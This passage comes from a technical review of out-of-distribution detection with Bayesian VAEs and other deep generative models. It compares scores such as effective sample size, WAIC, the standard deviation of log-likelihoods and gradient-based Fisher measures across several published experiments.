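| Effective sample size | 4.90 | 1.00 | 1.27 | Low |
| Entropy of the weights | 1.60 | 0.01 | 0.45 | Low |
| Standard deviation | 0.16 | 8.17 | 2.72 | High |

The last three scores separate the images even after the spread shrinks. Unlike WAIC and the average likelihood, they also stay the same when someone re-encodes the pixels.

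Unlike the standard deviation, the effective sample size depends on whether an outlier is high or low. Suppose four models give an image a log-likelihood of −230 and the fifth gives −330. The standard deviation is 44.7, which indicates extreme disagreement, but the effective sample size is 4.00 out of 5. If one model gives −230 and the other four give −330, the standard deviation is still 44.7, but the effective sample size drops to 1.00.

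This matters because importance sampling often produces low outliers when the encoder misses the codes that explain an image. One such failure on a familiar image could raise the standard deviation enough to cause a false alarm, but would hardly change the effective sample size. However, if encoders fail more often on unfamiliar images, the standard deviation's sensitivity to these failures could help detect those images.

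### How far the image would move the posterior

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato justify the effective sample size by the posterior update described earlier, which multiplies each model's probability by p(x\*|θ)/p(x\*|D) when x\* joins the training data. Replacing p(x\*|D) by the average likelihood over the M sampled models gives

p(x\*|θₘ) / p(x\*|D) ≈ p(x\*|θₘ) / [(1/M) Σⱼ p(x\*|θⱼ)] = M wₘ

Each sampled model starts with probability 1/M, so the weight wₘ is its posterior probability after the input is added. Adding the familiar image would move the five probabilities from 20% each to between 16% and 24%. Adding the unfamiliar one would raise the third model's probability to 99.9% and practically rule out the others.

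The name "effective sample size" comes from importance sampling. We can estimate the average of a function f over the new posterior without training new models by reusing the old ones and computing Σ wₘ f(θₘ). The effective sample size estimates how many models drawn directly from the new posterior would give an equally precise answer. All five old models remain useful after the familiar image, but only one does after the unfamiliar image.

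That estimate is rough. Martino, Elvira and Louzada (2016), in *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures*, define the quantity as M times a ratio of two variances and point out that 1/Σ wₘ² follows only after several approximations and strong assumptions. The two can differ substantially. For detection, however, the formula needs only to measure how unequal the weights have become, and it does so exactly:

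Σ (wₘ − 1/M)² = 1/ESS − 1/M

The left side is the squared Euclidean distance between the new probabilities and the old ones. The unsquared distance is 0.06 for the familiar image and 0.893 for the unfamiliar one, against a maximum of 0.894 for five models.

The entropy score has a similar interpretation. The KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones is

Σ wₘ log(M wₘ) = log M − H

so low entropy also means that the image would move the posterior far. When the models nearly agree, both scores are functions of the variance V of the log-likelihoods (here dividing by M instead of M − 1). The effective sample size is then about M/(1 + V) and the entropy about log M − V/2. For the familiar image V is 0.02, and the formulas give 4.90 and 1.60, as before. The effective sample size, the entropy and the standard deviation therefore rank images in nearly the same order when disagreement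 is slight, and part ways only when it is large.

Active learning also chooses training examples by how much they would change the posterior over the model's parameters, measured by a KL divergence or by the drop in the posterior's entropy. A detector that uses this measure rejects the images an active learner would choose. The two aims can conflict because an unusual but genuine shoe may also change the posterior a lot, and the detector would then flag it.

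An active learner usually chooses an example before anyone has labelled it, so it has to average the information over the possible labels. A VAE detector doesn't need to average because it already has the whole image. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato do average when they score a latent code instead of an image. They decode the code into 32 sampled images, compute the effective sample size for each, and take the mean. This version is meant for searches of the latent space, such as those for new molecules, which can reach codes that decode into something meaningless or invalid.

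The calculation can only reweight the five sampled models, whereas retraining with the unfamiliar image might produce decoders that explain it far better than any of them. An effective sample size of 1.00 therefore shows that the posterior would change a lot, but doesn't measure how much. Some later methods approximate the change from the gradient of one trained model instead of sampling several.

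A high effective sample size can also mislead. Martino and Elvira warn that the weights may be equal because all the samples lie close together or in a tail of the target distribution. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) likewise points out that the formula does not account for the samples' locations or similarity. Five near-copies of one decoder would have an effective sample size close to 5 on almost any image. The entropy and the standard deviation share this weakness, so agreement is evidence that an input is familiar only if the models differ enough that they could have disagreed.

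### What Proposition 1 establishes

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato also try to link the effective sample size to the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the old posterior to the new one. Estimated from the sampled models, it is

KL[p(θ|D) ‖ p(θ|D, x\*)] ≈ −(1/M) Σ log(M wₘ)

This equals the log of the average likelihood minus the average log-likelihood, which is half the alternative WAIC penalty. It is 0.01 for the familiar image and 9.19 for the unfamiliar one.

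Their Proposition 1 states that an image maximises the effective sample size if and only if it minimises this divergence, and minimises the effective sample size if and only if it maximises the divergence. The proof compares the extremes. When all weights are equal, the effective sample size is M and the divergence is 0. When one weight dominates, the effective sample size is at its lowest and the divergence is at its highest. The second equivalence requires every weight to stay above some small positive ε, because a single zero weight would make the divergence infinite.

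They describe the result as showing that maximising one quantity is equivalent to minimising the other. A detector, however, has to rank all the images between the extremes, and there the two can disagree. Consider two images scored by four models:

| Weights | Effective sample size | KL divergence, old to new | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.92 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| 0.499, 0.499, 0.001, 0.001 | 2.01 | 2.42 | 0.71 |

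The image in the top row is stranger by effective sample size, but the one in the bottom row is much stranger by divergence. The effective sample size depends mainly on the models that give the image the highest likelihood, because it squares the weights, while the divergence averages their logarithms and so depends heavily on the models that give the lowest. In the bottom row, two models are about 500 times less likely to produce the image than the other two, but reducing their weights from 0.001 to 0.000001 would barely change the effective sample size. Entropy puts the two images in the same order as the divergence, so it can also rank images differently from the effective sample size.

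Even the claim about extremes is guaranteed only if real images produce the best and worst sets of weights identified in the proof, and they may not. If no image gives exactly equal weights, the image with the highest effective sample size may not have the lowest divergence.

The AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the images, so Proposition 1 does not imply that the two quantities would detect equally well. This does not affect the posterior-change argument, because the link between the effective sample size and the Euclidean distance holds for every image. A lower score always means that the probabilities of the sampled models would move further in Euclidean distance.

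### Saturation

The effective sample size cannot fall below 1, and images can bring it close to that limit very quickly. For two models whose log-likelihoods differ by g nats, it equals

ESS = 1 + 1/cosh(g)

which is 1.65 for a difference of 1 nat, 1.10 for 3 nats, 1.01 for 5 nats and 1.0001 for 10 nats. These are small differences for an image. Over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, an average difference of 0.01 nats per value adds up to 31 nats.

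Saturation is a problem only when familiar images also reach the limit. For example, if the models differ by 10 nats on familiar images and by 30 on unfamiliar ones, both kinds score almost exactly 1. Tiny differences between the scores can still affect the AUROC, but they now depend mainly on the gap between the two models that give the image the highest likelihoods, which is a noisy measure of how much all M models disagree. With two models in double precision, the score rounds to exactly 1 when the gap exceeds about 37 nats, so images above that gap can't be ranked against each other.

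Adding models delays saturation only slightly. If an image's log-likelihoods follow a Gaussian with standard deviation s across the posterior, the effective sample size approaches M exp(−s²) as the number of models M grows. With 200 models, that is about 156 for s = 0.5 and 74 for s = 1. For s = 3 the formula gives 0.02, which is below the minimum possible value of 1, so 200 models are too few for it to hold. The actual score would typically be in the low single digits. At s = 10, the formula gives a value above 1 only with more than 10⁴³ models.

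The entropy has the same problem, because it uses the same weights and cannot fall below 0. Shrinking the differences between the log-likelihoods before normalising the weights would let both scores distinguish larger differences. Martino and colleagues' alternative count (Σ √wₘ)² does this, since it equals the effective sample size computed after halving every log-likelihood. For the unfamiliar image it gives 1.07 instead of 1.00. But halving only doubles the range over which the score is useful, and anyone using a stronger reduction would have to choose its size without any unfamiliar examples.

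The standard deviation has no upper limit and needs no such choice. It distinguishes a spread of 10 nats from one of 30 as easily as 0.1 from 0.3, which may be why it did better than the entropy in Glazunov and Zarras's experiments with SGHMC and Bayes by Backprop. The estimate is noisy with few models. For Gaussian log-likelihoods, the relative error is about 35% with five models and 5% with two hundred.

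*Logit Disagreement* (2025) applies these scores to Bayesian classifiers. It proposes comparing the logits that sampled classifiers give the predicted label, which are the raw outputs before conversion to probabilities, instead of the probabilities themselves. Two classifiers can both give a label a probability above 0.9999 even though their logits differ by 10, so comparing probabilities would hide the disagreement. Because logits can be negative, they cannot directly replace likelihoods in the formula for the weights, but their standard deviation can still be used.

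## What the experiments found

In 2018, Choi and colleagues trained ensembles of five models, each on the full training set but from different random starting weights. They scored images by WAIC, which penalizes disagreement between the models. With Glows trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, WAIC corrected the inversion, with an AUROC of 1.00 compared with 0.075 for a single Glow's likelihood. Later experiments with VAEs show that disagreement often separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones, but less dependably than this result suggested. Its success depends on how researchers obtain the models and which score they use.

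### Five models trained separately

Choi and colleagues used VAEs for the greyscale datasets. On Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST, a single VAE's likelihood scored 0.423 and WAIC scored 0.766. WAIC also raised the score from 0.568 to 0.796 against Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, and from 0.920 to 0.987 against NotMNIST, which contains letters in many typefaces.

However, the KL penalty in the ELBO scored 0.871 on the digits without an ensemble. A detector based on a classifier trained with labels scored 0.941.

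The unfamiliar images also influenced how the VAEs were trained. In early runs with VAEs trained on Fashion-MNIST, both likelihood and WAIC did badly on every unfamiliar collection. Choi and colleagues found that clothing and digits had similar reconstruction terms, although the reconstructed digits were barely recognisable. They retrained the ensemble with a weight of 0.1 on the KL penalty, which favours accurate reconstruction, and detection improved. Someone without digits to test on would not have known to change the weight. The 0.766 presumably comes from the retrained ensemble, because the published results for Fashion-MNIST include several near-perfect scores.

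WAIC could not detect CIFAR-10 photographs turned upside down. Its AUROC was 0.504, against 0.842 for a detector that used a trained classifier. Flipping a photograph keeps its colours and hardly changes how neighbouring pixels relate, so the result fits Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that flows mainly learn local correlations. Choi and colleagues also tested VAEs on credit-card transactions, half of them fraudulent, and the ensemble raised the AUROC only from 0.946 to 0.947.

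### Attempts to repeat the WAIC result

A year later, Nalisnick and colleagues reported in a footnote to *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that they could not replicate WAIC's performance. Their experiments used Glow, PixelCNN and a VAE, including the kind of model that had achieved the perfect score on house numbers.

A rough calculation suggests how two careful groups could get opposite results. In Nalisnick and colleagues' 2018 experiments, Glow's average log-likelihood was about 2,300 nats higher for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 photographs. If the variance across models is negligible for the photographs, it must exceed 2,300 for the house numbers, a standard deviation of about 48 nats, for WAIC to cancel this advantage. With a standard deviation of 60 nats, the penalty is 3,600 and WAIC ranks the typical house number correctly, but with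 40 nats, the penalty is 1,600 and WAIC fails. The difference between 40 and 60 nats is less than 0.01 nats per pixel value, so small differences in training could decide the outcome. Nobody has shown that this accounts for the failed replication.

WAIC also did worse in later experiments with VAEs. On Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST, Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato obtained 0.541 with five independently trained VAEs, slightly below the 0.557 for a single VAE's likelihood. Glazunov and Zarras obtained between 0.199 and 0.595, depending on how they sampled the weights. None of these experiments used the same architecture and training as Choi and colleagues. They show that the 0.766 does not carry over to other VAEs, but they don't test the result with Glow.

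### Sampled decoders against the older scores

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato compared the effective sample size with four other scores. They used the same convolutional VAE architecture throughout and tested on 5,000 images from each collection. The table gives the AUROCs. The held-out results are averages over five choices of missing classes.

| Score | Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST | SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST, held-out classes |
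|---|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size, shared encoder | 0.904 | 0.807 | 0.693 |
| Effective sample size, paired encoders | 0.921 | 0.814 | 0.683 |
| Log-likelihood of one VAE | 0.557 | 0.574 | 0.565 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.617 | 0.570 | 0.560 |
| Typicality | 0.482 | 0.395 | 0.482 |
| WAIC, five VAEs | 0.541 | 0.293 | 0.446 |

The effective sample size beat every other score on all three tests. Its margin was largest on digits and smallest on held-out clothing, where even the better version had an FPR80 of 54%. This means that a cut-off that correctly classifies 80% of one class misclassifies 54% of the other.

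The two Bayesian versions differ much less from each other than from the older scores. With 5,000 images from each collection, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.004, so the difference between 0.807 and 0.814 may be due to the choice of test images. The gap between 0.904 and 0.921 is too large for that explanation, but another training run might have changed it, and the published table does not report the spread across repeated runs.

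Two of the older scores were at a disadvantage. Ren and colleagues' likelihood ratio had reached 0.996 on Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST with a PixelCNN++, but it lost most of its advantage when the model was a VAE. The typicality test was designed for batches. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, the test used a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST and flagged 37% of MNIST batches of two images and 96% of batches of 25. It wrongly flagged 3% and 4% of Fashion-MNIST batches of those sizes. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato gave the test one image at a time, which is the right comparison for their problem but does not show that the test fails on batches.

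The comparison with WAIC changes both the score and the models. The effective sample size used decoders sampled with SGHMC, while WAIC used five separately trained VAEs. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato do not report either score for the other set of models or state how many models they sampled, so readers cannot tell from their table how much of the improvement came from the score and how much from the models.

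The WAIC figures suggest that the models used affected the results. On SVHN vs CIFAR-10, the log-likelihood of one VAE gave an AUROC of 0.574, while WAIC, which subtracts the variance of five such VAEs' log-likelihoods from their mean, gave 0.293. If the mean alone ranks images in about the same way as one VAE, subtracting the variance caused the drop. The five VAEs must then have disagreed more about many of the familiar house numbers than about the unfamiliar photographs, the reverse of what the method assumes. The same reasoning applies, less strongly, to the held-out clothing.

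### Which direction counts as the hard one

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato trained on SVHN and treated CIFAR-10 as unfamiliar, whereas the well-known failure of Glow and PixelCNN occurs when they are trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN. They explain in a footnote that their VAE's likelihood was poor at detecting unfamiliar images when trained on SVHN and decent when trained on CIFAR-10, contrary to what Nalisnick and colleagues had found.

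It makes sense for a study of how to repair the likelihood to test the direction in which it fails. However, a likelihood AUROC of 0.574 means that the likelihoods of the two collections largely overlap, with the photographs slightly less likely. With Glow, almost every house number is more likely than almost every photograph. Glazunov and Zarras's VAEs did not show such a strong inversion on colour images either, as their average likelihood scored about 0.60 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and between 0.57 and 0.59 on SVHN vs CIFAR-10. The good results for Bayesian VAEs on colour images therefore come from models whose likelihood was nearly uninformative, and they do not show that disagreement would overcome a strong inversion.

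### The same models under different scores

Glazunov and Zarras made the comparison that the earlier study lacked. They sampled 200 decoders with each of three methods and applied every score to the same models. They used one architecture for the greyscale images and another for the colour images, trained every model for 1,000 epochs and tested on 5,120 images. The table gives the AUROCs for both dataset pairs in both directions.

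| Familiar vs unfamiliar | Sampling method | Average likelihood | WAIC | Effective sample size | Entropy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST | Bayes by Backprop | 0.404 | 0.595 | 0.964 | 0.980 | 0.996 |
| | SGHMC | 0.404 | 0.558 | 0.953 | 0.973 | 0.996 |
| | SWAG | 0.251 | 0.199 | 0.800 | 0.825 | 0.199 |
| MNIST vs Fashion-MNIST | Bayes by Backprop | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
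| | SGHMC | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.973 | 0.985 | 0.999 |
| | SWAG | 0.968 | 0.804 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.804 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | Bayes by Backprop | 0.597 | 0.612 | 0.812 | 0.848 | 0.900 |
| | SGHMC | 0.604 | 0.624 | 0.804 | 0.846 | 0.925 |
| | SWAG | 0.603 | 0.643 | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.713 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | Bayes by Backprop | 0.587 | 0.645 | 0.852 | 0.878 | 0.933 |
| | SGHMC | 0.571 | 0.622 | 0.853 | 0.879 | 0.947 |
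| | SWAG | 0.590 | 0.628 | 0.776 | 0.800 | 0.593 |

Performance depends heavily on the choice of score, even with the same models. On Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST, the same 200 SGHMC decoders give 0.558 under WAIC and 0.953 under the effective sample size. Averaging the likelihoods of 200 models gives 0.404, so using a large ensemble is not enough to correct the likelihood.

The SGHMC rows also come close to replicating Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato's main result. Glazunov and Zarras used the same sampler with the same step size and friction, and sampled only the decoder, as in the earlier study's shared-encoder version. Their effective sample size scored 0.953 on Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST, against 0.904 in the earlier study, and 0.853 on SVHN vs CIFAR-10, against 0.807. The architectures differed, and the number of models may have too, so the higher figures do not necessarily mean that Glazunov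 and Zarras sampled better. Both groups, however, found that effective sample size had an advantage over the likelihood. Glazunov and Zarras did not test held-out clothing classes, so only one study supports the 0.693 on the hardest test.

The MNIST-trained rows provide little evidence about disagreement, because the average likelihood is already almost perfect with two of the three sampling methods. But anyone who tested WAIC only in this direction would have concluded that it works.

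The standard deviation beat the effective sample size on all four pairs with Bayes by Backprop and SGHMC, but lost on all four with SWAG. Some of the advantage may come from choosing the new scores after seeing results on the same collections. The better score also depends on the sampling method, and a user without unfamiliar examples would have no direct way to check which score suits their models.

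### Why the standard deviation reversed under SWAG

On Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST, the standard deviation scored 0.996 with SGHMC and 0.199 with SWAG. The low SWAG score means that the SWAG decoders usually disagreed more about familiar clothing than about unfamiliar digits. The effective sample size of the same decoders scored 0.800, however, so their likelihoods still contained information that could help identify the digits as unfamiliar.

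These two results can both hold because a few very low likelihoods raise the standard deviation but hardly change the effective sample size. Some weights that SWAG draws may give poor decoders. A poor decoder could lose many nats on a detailed garment and fewer on a digit, which is mostly black pixels. That would raise the standard deviation more on clothing than on digits. Glazunov and Zarras do not test this explanation, but a simple check would be to narrow SWAG's Gaussian and see whether the reversal disappears.

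The WAIC results indirectly support this. WAIC and the standard deviation had the same AUROC to four decimal places on this pair (0.1990) and on MNIST vs Fashion-MNIST (0.8037), probably because the variance was so large that it determined almost the whole WAIC ranking. For the variance to outweigh the differences in mean log-likelihood between garments, the SWAG decoders must have differed widely even on familiar images. The two scores differed on the colour images, where the mean evidently still affected the WAIC ranking.

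The FPR80 values seem to contradict this reading. Two scores that rank the images identically should have the same AUPRC and FPR80, but on Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST the FPR80 was 99.8% for WAIC and 94.4% for the standard deviation. The difference would make sense if the code treated familiar images as the positive class for WAIC, where a high value means familiar, and unfamiliar images as the positive class for the standard deviation. If so, only the AUROCs are comparable across scores, because they do not depend on which class is treated as positive.

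### Opposite results on house numbers

The results disagree most on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN. The standard deviation of the log-likelihoods had an AUROC of 0.925 with SGHMC, while the variance between five Bernoulli autoencoders had an AUROC of 0.086 in Yong and colleagues' 2020 experiments. Standard deviation and variance rank inputs identically, so the choice between them doesn't explain the gap. The likelihood was about equally uninformative in both cases, with an AUROC of 0.604 for the sampled VAEs and 0.603 for the autoencoders.

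Glazunov and Zarras drew 200 decoders from one sampling run and estimated the whole likelihood, including the integral over codes. Yong and colleagues trained five autoencoders separately, with no random code, and scored only the reconstruction. Any of these differences could explain why the results differ. Separate training is one possible cause, because on colour images Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato's five VAEs also appear to have disagreed less about unfamiliar inputs than familiar ones. But Choi and colleagues' five separately trained Glows disagreed more about the unfamiliar images, which were house numbers.

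Choi and colleagues looked at where the Glows placed the images in their Gaussian code space, and found that the codes' distance from the origin varied more between models for SVHN and CelebA than for CIFAR-10. They suggest that likelihoods for very different images are sensitive to a model's starting weights and design settings. That would explain their result with the Glows, but not why the autoencoders gave the opposite result.

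The three studies of VAEs and Glows differ in the model, the source of the ensemble and the score all at once, so comparing their results cannot isolate the effect of any one of these. An experiment that trained five VAEs separately, sampled five more from one SGHMC run and scored both sets the same way would settle part of the question.

### Codes instead of images

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato also tested the version of their score for latent codes, which they designed for searching the latent space for objects with a desired property. Testing it requires codes labelled as familiar or unfamiliar, but no such labels exist.

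They made their own labels. They trained the shared-encoder version on Fashion-MNIST and drew 10,000 codes from a Gaussian with variance 10,000 in each coordinate. They then decoded each code into 32 images and passed the images to five classifiers trained on Fashion-MNIST. The proxy for unfamiliarity was the average of

H[(1/5) Σ p(y|x,wⱼ)] − (1/5) Σ H[p(y|x,wⱼ)]

where wⱼ are the weights of classifier j, y is the class label and H is the entropy. The first term is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction and the second is the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. If all five classifiers are certain that an image shows a bag, the proxy is 0. If each is certain of a different class, it is log 5, or 1.61. If all five are equally unsure in the same way, it is again 0. The half of the codes with the lowest values counted as in-distribution.

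The expected effective sample size did better than both a code's distance from the shell where most draws from the prior lie and the code's log-probability under the distribution of encoded training images. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato show this result as a curve and give no AUROC.

This evidence is weaker than the image results. Each coordinate of a test code has a standard deviation of 100, compared with 1 under the prior. In ten dimensions, a typical draw from the prior lies about 3 units from the origin, and a typical test code lies about 300 units away. Practically all the test codes are therefore out-of-distribution in the ordinary sense, yet the procedure labels half of them familiar. This label means only that the five classifiers agree about the decoded images, which may include a shapeless blur that they all classify as a bag.

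The labels also give the score an advantage. Both the labels and the score measure disagreement between neural networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, and the images used to produce the labels come from the same sampled decoders used to compute the score. The two competing scores depend only on where a code lies. The test therefore shows that disagreement between decoders predicts disagreement between classifiers better than distance does. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato present it as a first step towards a benchmark, which seems fair.

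In *Improving Black-Box Optimization in VAE Latent Space Using Decoder Uncertainty* (2021), Notin, Hernández-Lobato and Gal used the decoder's epistemic uncertainty to keep searches away from unreliable codes. They tested this on digits, arithmetic expressions and molecules, and report a better trade-off between the property they were optimising and the validity of the results. Fixed rules can determine whether an expression or a molecule is valid, so those tests do not need classifiers to supply labels.

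### Doubt about the verdict

Disagreement could also help identify which of a detector's verdicts are unreliable. Yong and Brintrup (2022), in *Bayesian autoencoders with uncertainty quantification*, tested this on eight tabular datasets and on eight tasks with sensor data, four from a hydraulic system and four from a metal-forging plant. Most of their models were plain autoencoders with a distribution over the weights, with a VAE included for comparison.

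Their procedure turns each sampled model's negative log-likelihood into an anomaly probability, for instance the share of training examples with a lower value. The average over the models, p̄, gives the verdict. The law of total variance then splits the uncertainty about the verdict into two parts:

(1/M) Σ pₘ(1 − pₘ) + Var(pₘ)

where pₘ is the probability from model m. The first part is aleatoric and the second is epistemic. The detector withholds its most uncertain verdicts, and the measure of success is how much accuracy improves on the rest. Accuracy here is the geometric mean of the share of anomalies caught and the share of normal examples accepted. The table gives the average improvement in percentage points.

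| Uncertainty measure | Tabular data | Hydraulic system | Forging plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic part | 2.2 | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| Aleatoric part | 4.0 | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| Total | 4.8 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| Variance of the log-likelihood | −0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The variance of the log-likelihood, which ranks images in the same order as Glazunov and Zarras's standard deviation, hardly helped and sometimes hurt. This is not evidence against it as a detector of unfamiliar inputs, because the variance can be high even when classifying an input as an anomaly is almost certainly right. For example, if some models give an extreme sensor reading a log-likelihood of −500 nats and others give it −900, the variance is very large, but both values are low enough to mark the reading as an anomaly.

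Total uncertainty depends only on the models' average probability p̄, because its aleatoric and epistemic parts always add up to p̄(1 − p̄). If three models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the aleatoric part is 0.143 and the epistemic part is 0.107. If all three give 0.5, the parts are 0.25 and 0. The total is 0.25 in both cases. Rejecting verdicts by total uncertainty therefore removes those whose average probability is closest to one half, whether or not the models agree. The good results for total uncertainty thus don't show that disagreement is informative. A single deterministic autoencoder, which has no epistemic part, achieved improvements of 4.3, 2.9 and 6.3 points.

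Even before rejecting anything, an ensemble of ten autoencoders was more accurate on average than a single one: about 93.5% against 85.2% on the hydraulic tasks, 83.4% against 80.3% on the tabular data, and 78.2% against 77.6% on the forging data. So averaging can improve detection outside images, where the inversion is rarer. The figures are probably optimistic, because Yong and Brintrup generally report results for whichever way of converting likelihoods to probabilities gave the highest accuracy after rejection, and measuring that accuracy requires labelled anomalies.

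## Asking one trained model how far it would have to change

Scoring one image with 200 sampled decoders takes thousands of decoder passes. A single trained VAE can give an approximate answer if the plausible models all lie close to it, because a small change in the weights changes an image's log-likelihood almost linearly:

log p(x|θ) ≈ log p(x|θ\*) + gᵀ(θ − θ\*)

Here θ\* is the trained setting of the weights and g is the gradient of log p(x|θ) with respect to them, taken at θ\*. If the posterior is roughly a Gaussian with mean θ\* and covariance Σ, then

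Var[log p(x|θ)] ≈ gᵀΣg

The square root of this quantity estimates the standard deviation that Glazunov and Zarras computed from their 200 decoders.

The Laplace approximation supplies Σ as the inverse of the Hessian. For a model that fits its N training images well, the Hessian is close to N times the Fisher information matrix,

F = E[g(y)g(y)ᵀ], with y drawn from the model

which records how large the gradients usually are and how they vary together. The variance becomes

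Var[log p(x|θ)] ≈ (1/N) gᵀF⁻¹g

In the earlier Gaussian example with an unknown mean, g is x and F is 1, so the formula gives x²/N. The exact variance was x²/N + 1/(2N²), so the approximation omits only the small second term.

*Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) derives the same expression from how much the fit would improve if the model were retrained with x added to the training set. To second order, the best weights move by (1/N)F⁻¹g, and the log-posterior rises by (1/2N)gᵀF⁻¹g. This rise is half the variance across plausible models, so both quantities rank images identically as long as the approximation holds.

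For images drawn from the model itself, the average of gᵀF⁻¹g is exactly the number of weights. With a million well-determined decoder weights and 60,000 training images, the log-likelihood of a familiar image would therefore have a standard deviation of about 4 nats. That is enough to reduce the effective sample size of 200 models to the low single digits. Redundant weights reduce this standard deviation.

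The linear approximation describes only one region of the weights, so it misses any disagreement between VAEs whose training ended in different regions. Detectors also have to use the gradient of the ELBO, because a VAE's log-likelihood is intractable. This gradient matches that of the log-likelihood only if the encoder gives the exact posterior distribution over codes. If the encoder gives poor codes for an unfamiliar image, the ELBO gradient can be large even when the image's likelihood hardly depends on the weights.

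### Replacing the Fisher matrix

No detector for a large network uses the full Fisher information matrix F. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* that storing it for their Glow model, which has 44 million weights, would take about 7,700 terabytes. Redundant weights can also make F impossible to invert.

The crudest substitute for F is the identity matrix, which turns the score into the squared length of the gradient. Suppose familiar images typically have a gradient of 10 for one weight and 0.1 for another, and an unfamiliar image has gradients of 10 and 1. The familiar and unfamiliar gradient vectors have almost the same length, 10.00 and 10.05. Dividing each squared gradient by its usual squared value gives totals of 2 for the familiar image and 101 for the unfamiliar one. A diagonal approximation to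 F does this for every weight, but ignores correlations between weights.

Choi, Yoon and colleagues also use EKFAC, which keeps some of the correlations within a layer. It builds each layer's part of F from two matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each matrix has a million entries, while the full block has 10¹². Their detector standardises each layer's score by its mean and standard deviation on training images, then takes the largest result.

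Dauncey and colleagues treat each layer's part of F as a multiple of the identity, so a layer contributes only the squared length of its gradient. They estimated small pieces of F and found that diagonal entries were, on average, about five times as large as off-diagonal ones. This is weak support for ignoring the off-diagonal entries, because in a piece covering 50 weights, the 49 in each row would together be nearly ten times the size of the diagonal one.

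Their detector takes the log of the squared length of each layer's gradient on familiar images kept out of training, and fits a Gaussian to each layer's values. A test image's score is the sum of its negative log-densities under these Gaussians, so unusually small and unusually large gradients both raise it. At the origin of the 784-dimensional Gaussian, g is zero, so gᵀΣg indicates perfect agreement, but this score would flag the point.

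Like disagreement scores, the gradient of an image's log-density has the advantage that it does not change when the image is re-encoded. Dauncey and colleagues prove that this also holds for the gradient of the ELBO. They found that the likelihood itself does change, by 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension when they converted 20 CIFAR-10 images from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and value. For comparison, the average gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN under Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow was 1.07 bits per dimension.

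### How well gradients detect unfamiliar images

*Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* compares several scores on the same hierarchical VAE, which has more than one layer of latent codes. The table gives the AUROCs for single images.

| Score | Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.262 | 0.064 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.871 | 0.807 |
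| Gradient scaled by a diagonal F | 0.958 | 0.734 |
| Typicality | 0.488 | 0.868 |
| Scaled gradient and typicality combined | 0.938 | 0.860 |

On the colour images, this VAE's likelihood almost always ranks house numbers and photographs in the wrong order, but the length of its gradient still separates most house numbers from photographs.

Scaling by the diagonal helped on the greyscale images and hurt on the colour ones. One suggested reason is that the diagonal approximation gets worse as the number of weights grows. A more serious problem is that the unscaled length fails badly when the training images are SVHN and the unfamiliar ones are CIFAR-10. House numbers may produce larger gradients than photographs, whichever of the two the model was trained on. Training choices also matter, since two Glow models with different optimisers but similar likelihoods gave 0.890 and 0.771 for the gradient's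 length on Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST.

Each part of the combined score can detect anomalies that the other misses. In a Gaussian model with an unknown mean, typicality detects a point at the origin, but the scaled gradient does not. Typicality misses a pair of samples whose coordinates are all positive, because each sample has a typical length. The scaled gradient detects the pair because their sum is unusually long, although it could not detect either sample alone.

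To combine the tests, the method converts each score to a p-value, the share of held-out familiar images with a value at least as extreme. It then computes

−2(log p₁ + log p₂)

If the two tests are independent on familiar images, the combined statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, so a user can set a false-alarm rate without unfamiliar examples. Two p-values of 0.05, for example, combine to about 0.017. On CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, two similar collections of photographs with different classes, every score stayed below 0.60.

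Dauncey and colleagues' layer-by-layer score worked well with Glow. Across all 20 ordered pairs of five colour image datasets, its AUROC for single images averaged 0.85, compared with 0.73 for typicality. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN it reached 0.875. With diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, it scored only 0.557 on that pair, compared with 0.901 for typicality.

With VAEs, the detector averaged 0.54, barely better than guessing, and typicality averaged 0.50. Dauncey and colleagues attribute this to the quality of their VAEs, which produced images with plausible colours but little recognisable content. The VAEs also had only 48 layers, compared with Glow's 1,353, so the detector had far fewer gradient lengths to combine.

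Choi, Yoon and colleagues got better results from a VAE. After training on CIFAR-10, their detector scored 0.778 against CelebA faces, while Dauncey and colleagues' scored 0.469 on the same pair. The VAEs, the approximations to F and the rules for combining layers all differed, so the comparison doesn't show that EKFAC caused the improvement.

### Likelihood regret

Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, actually refit part of the model to each test image. Their procedure has four steps:

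1. Estimate the image's log-likelihood with the trained VAE, using importance sampling.
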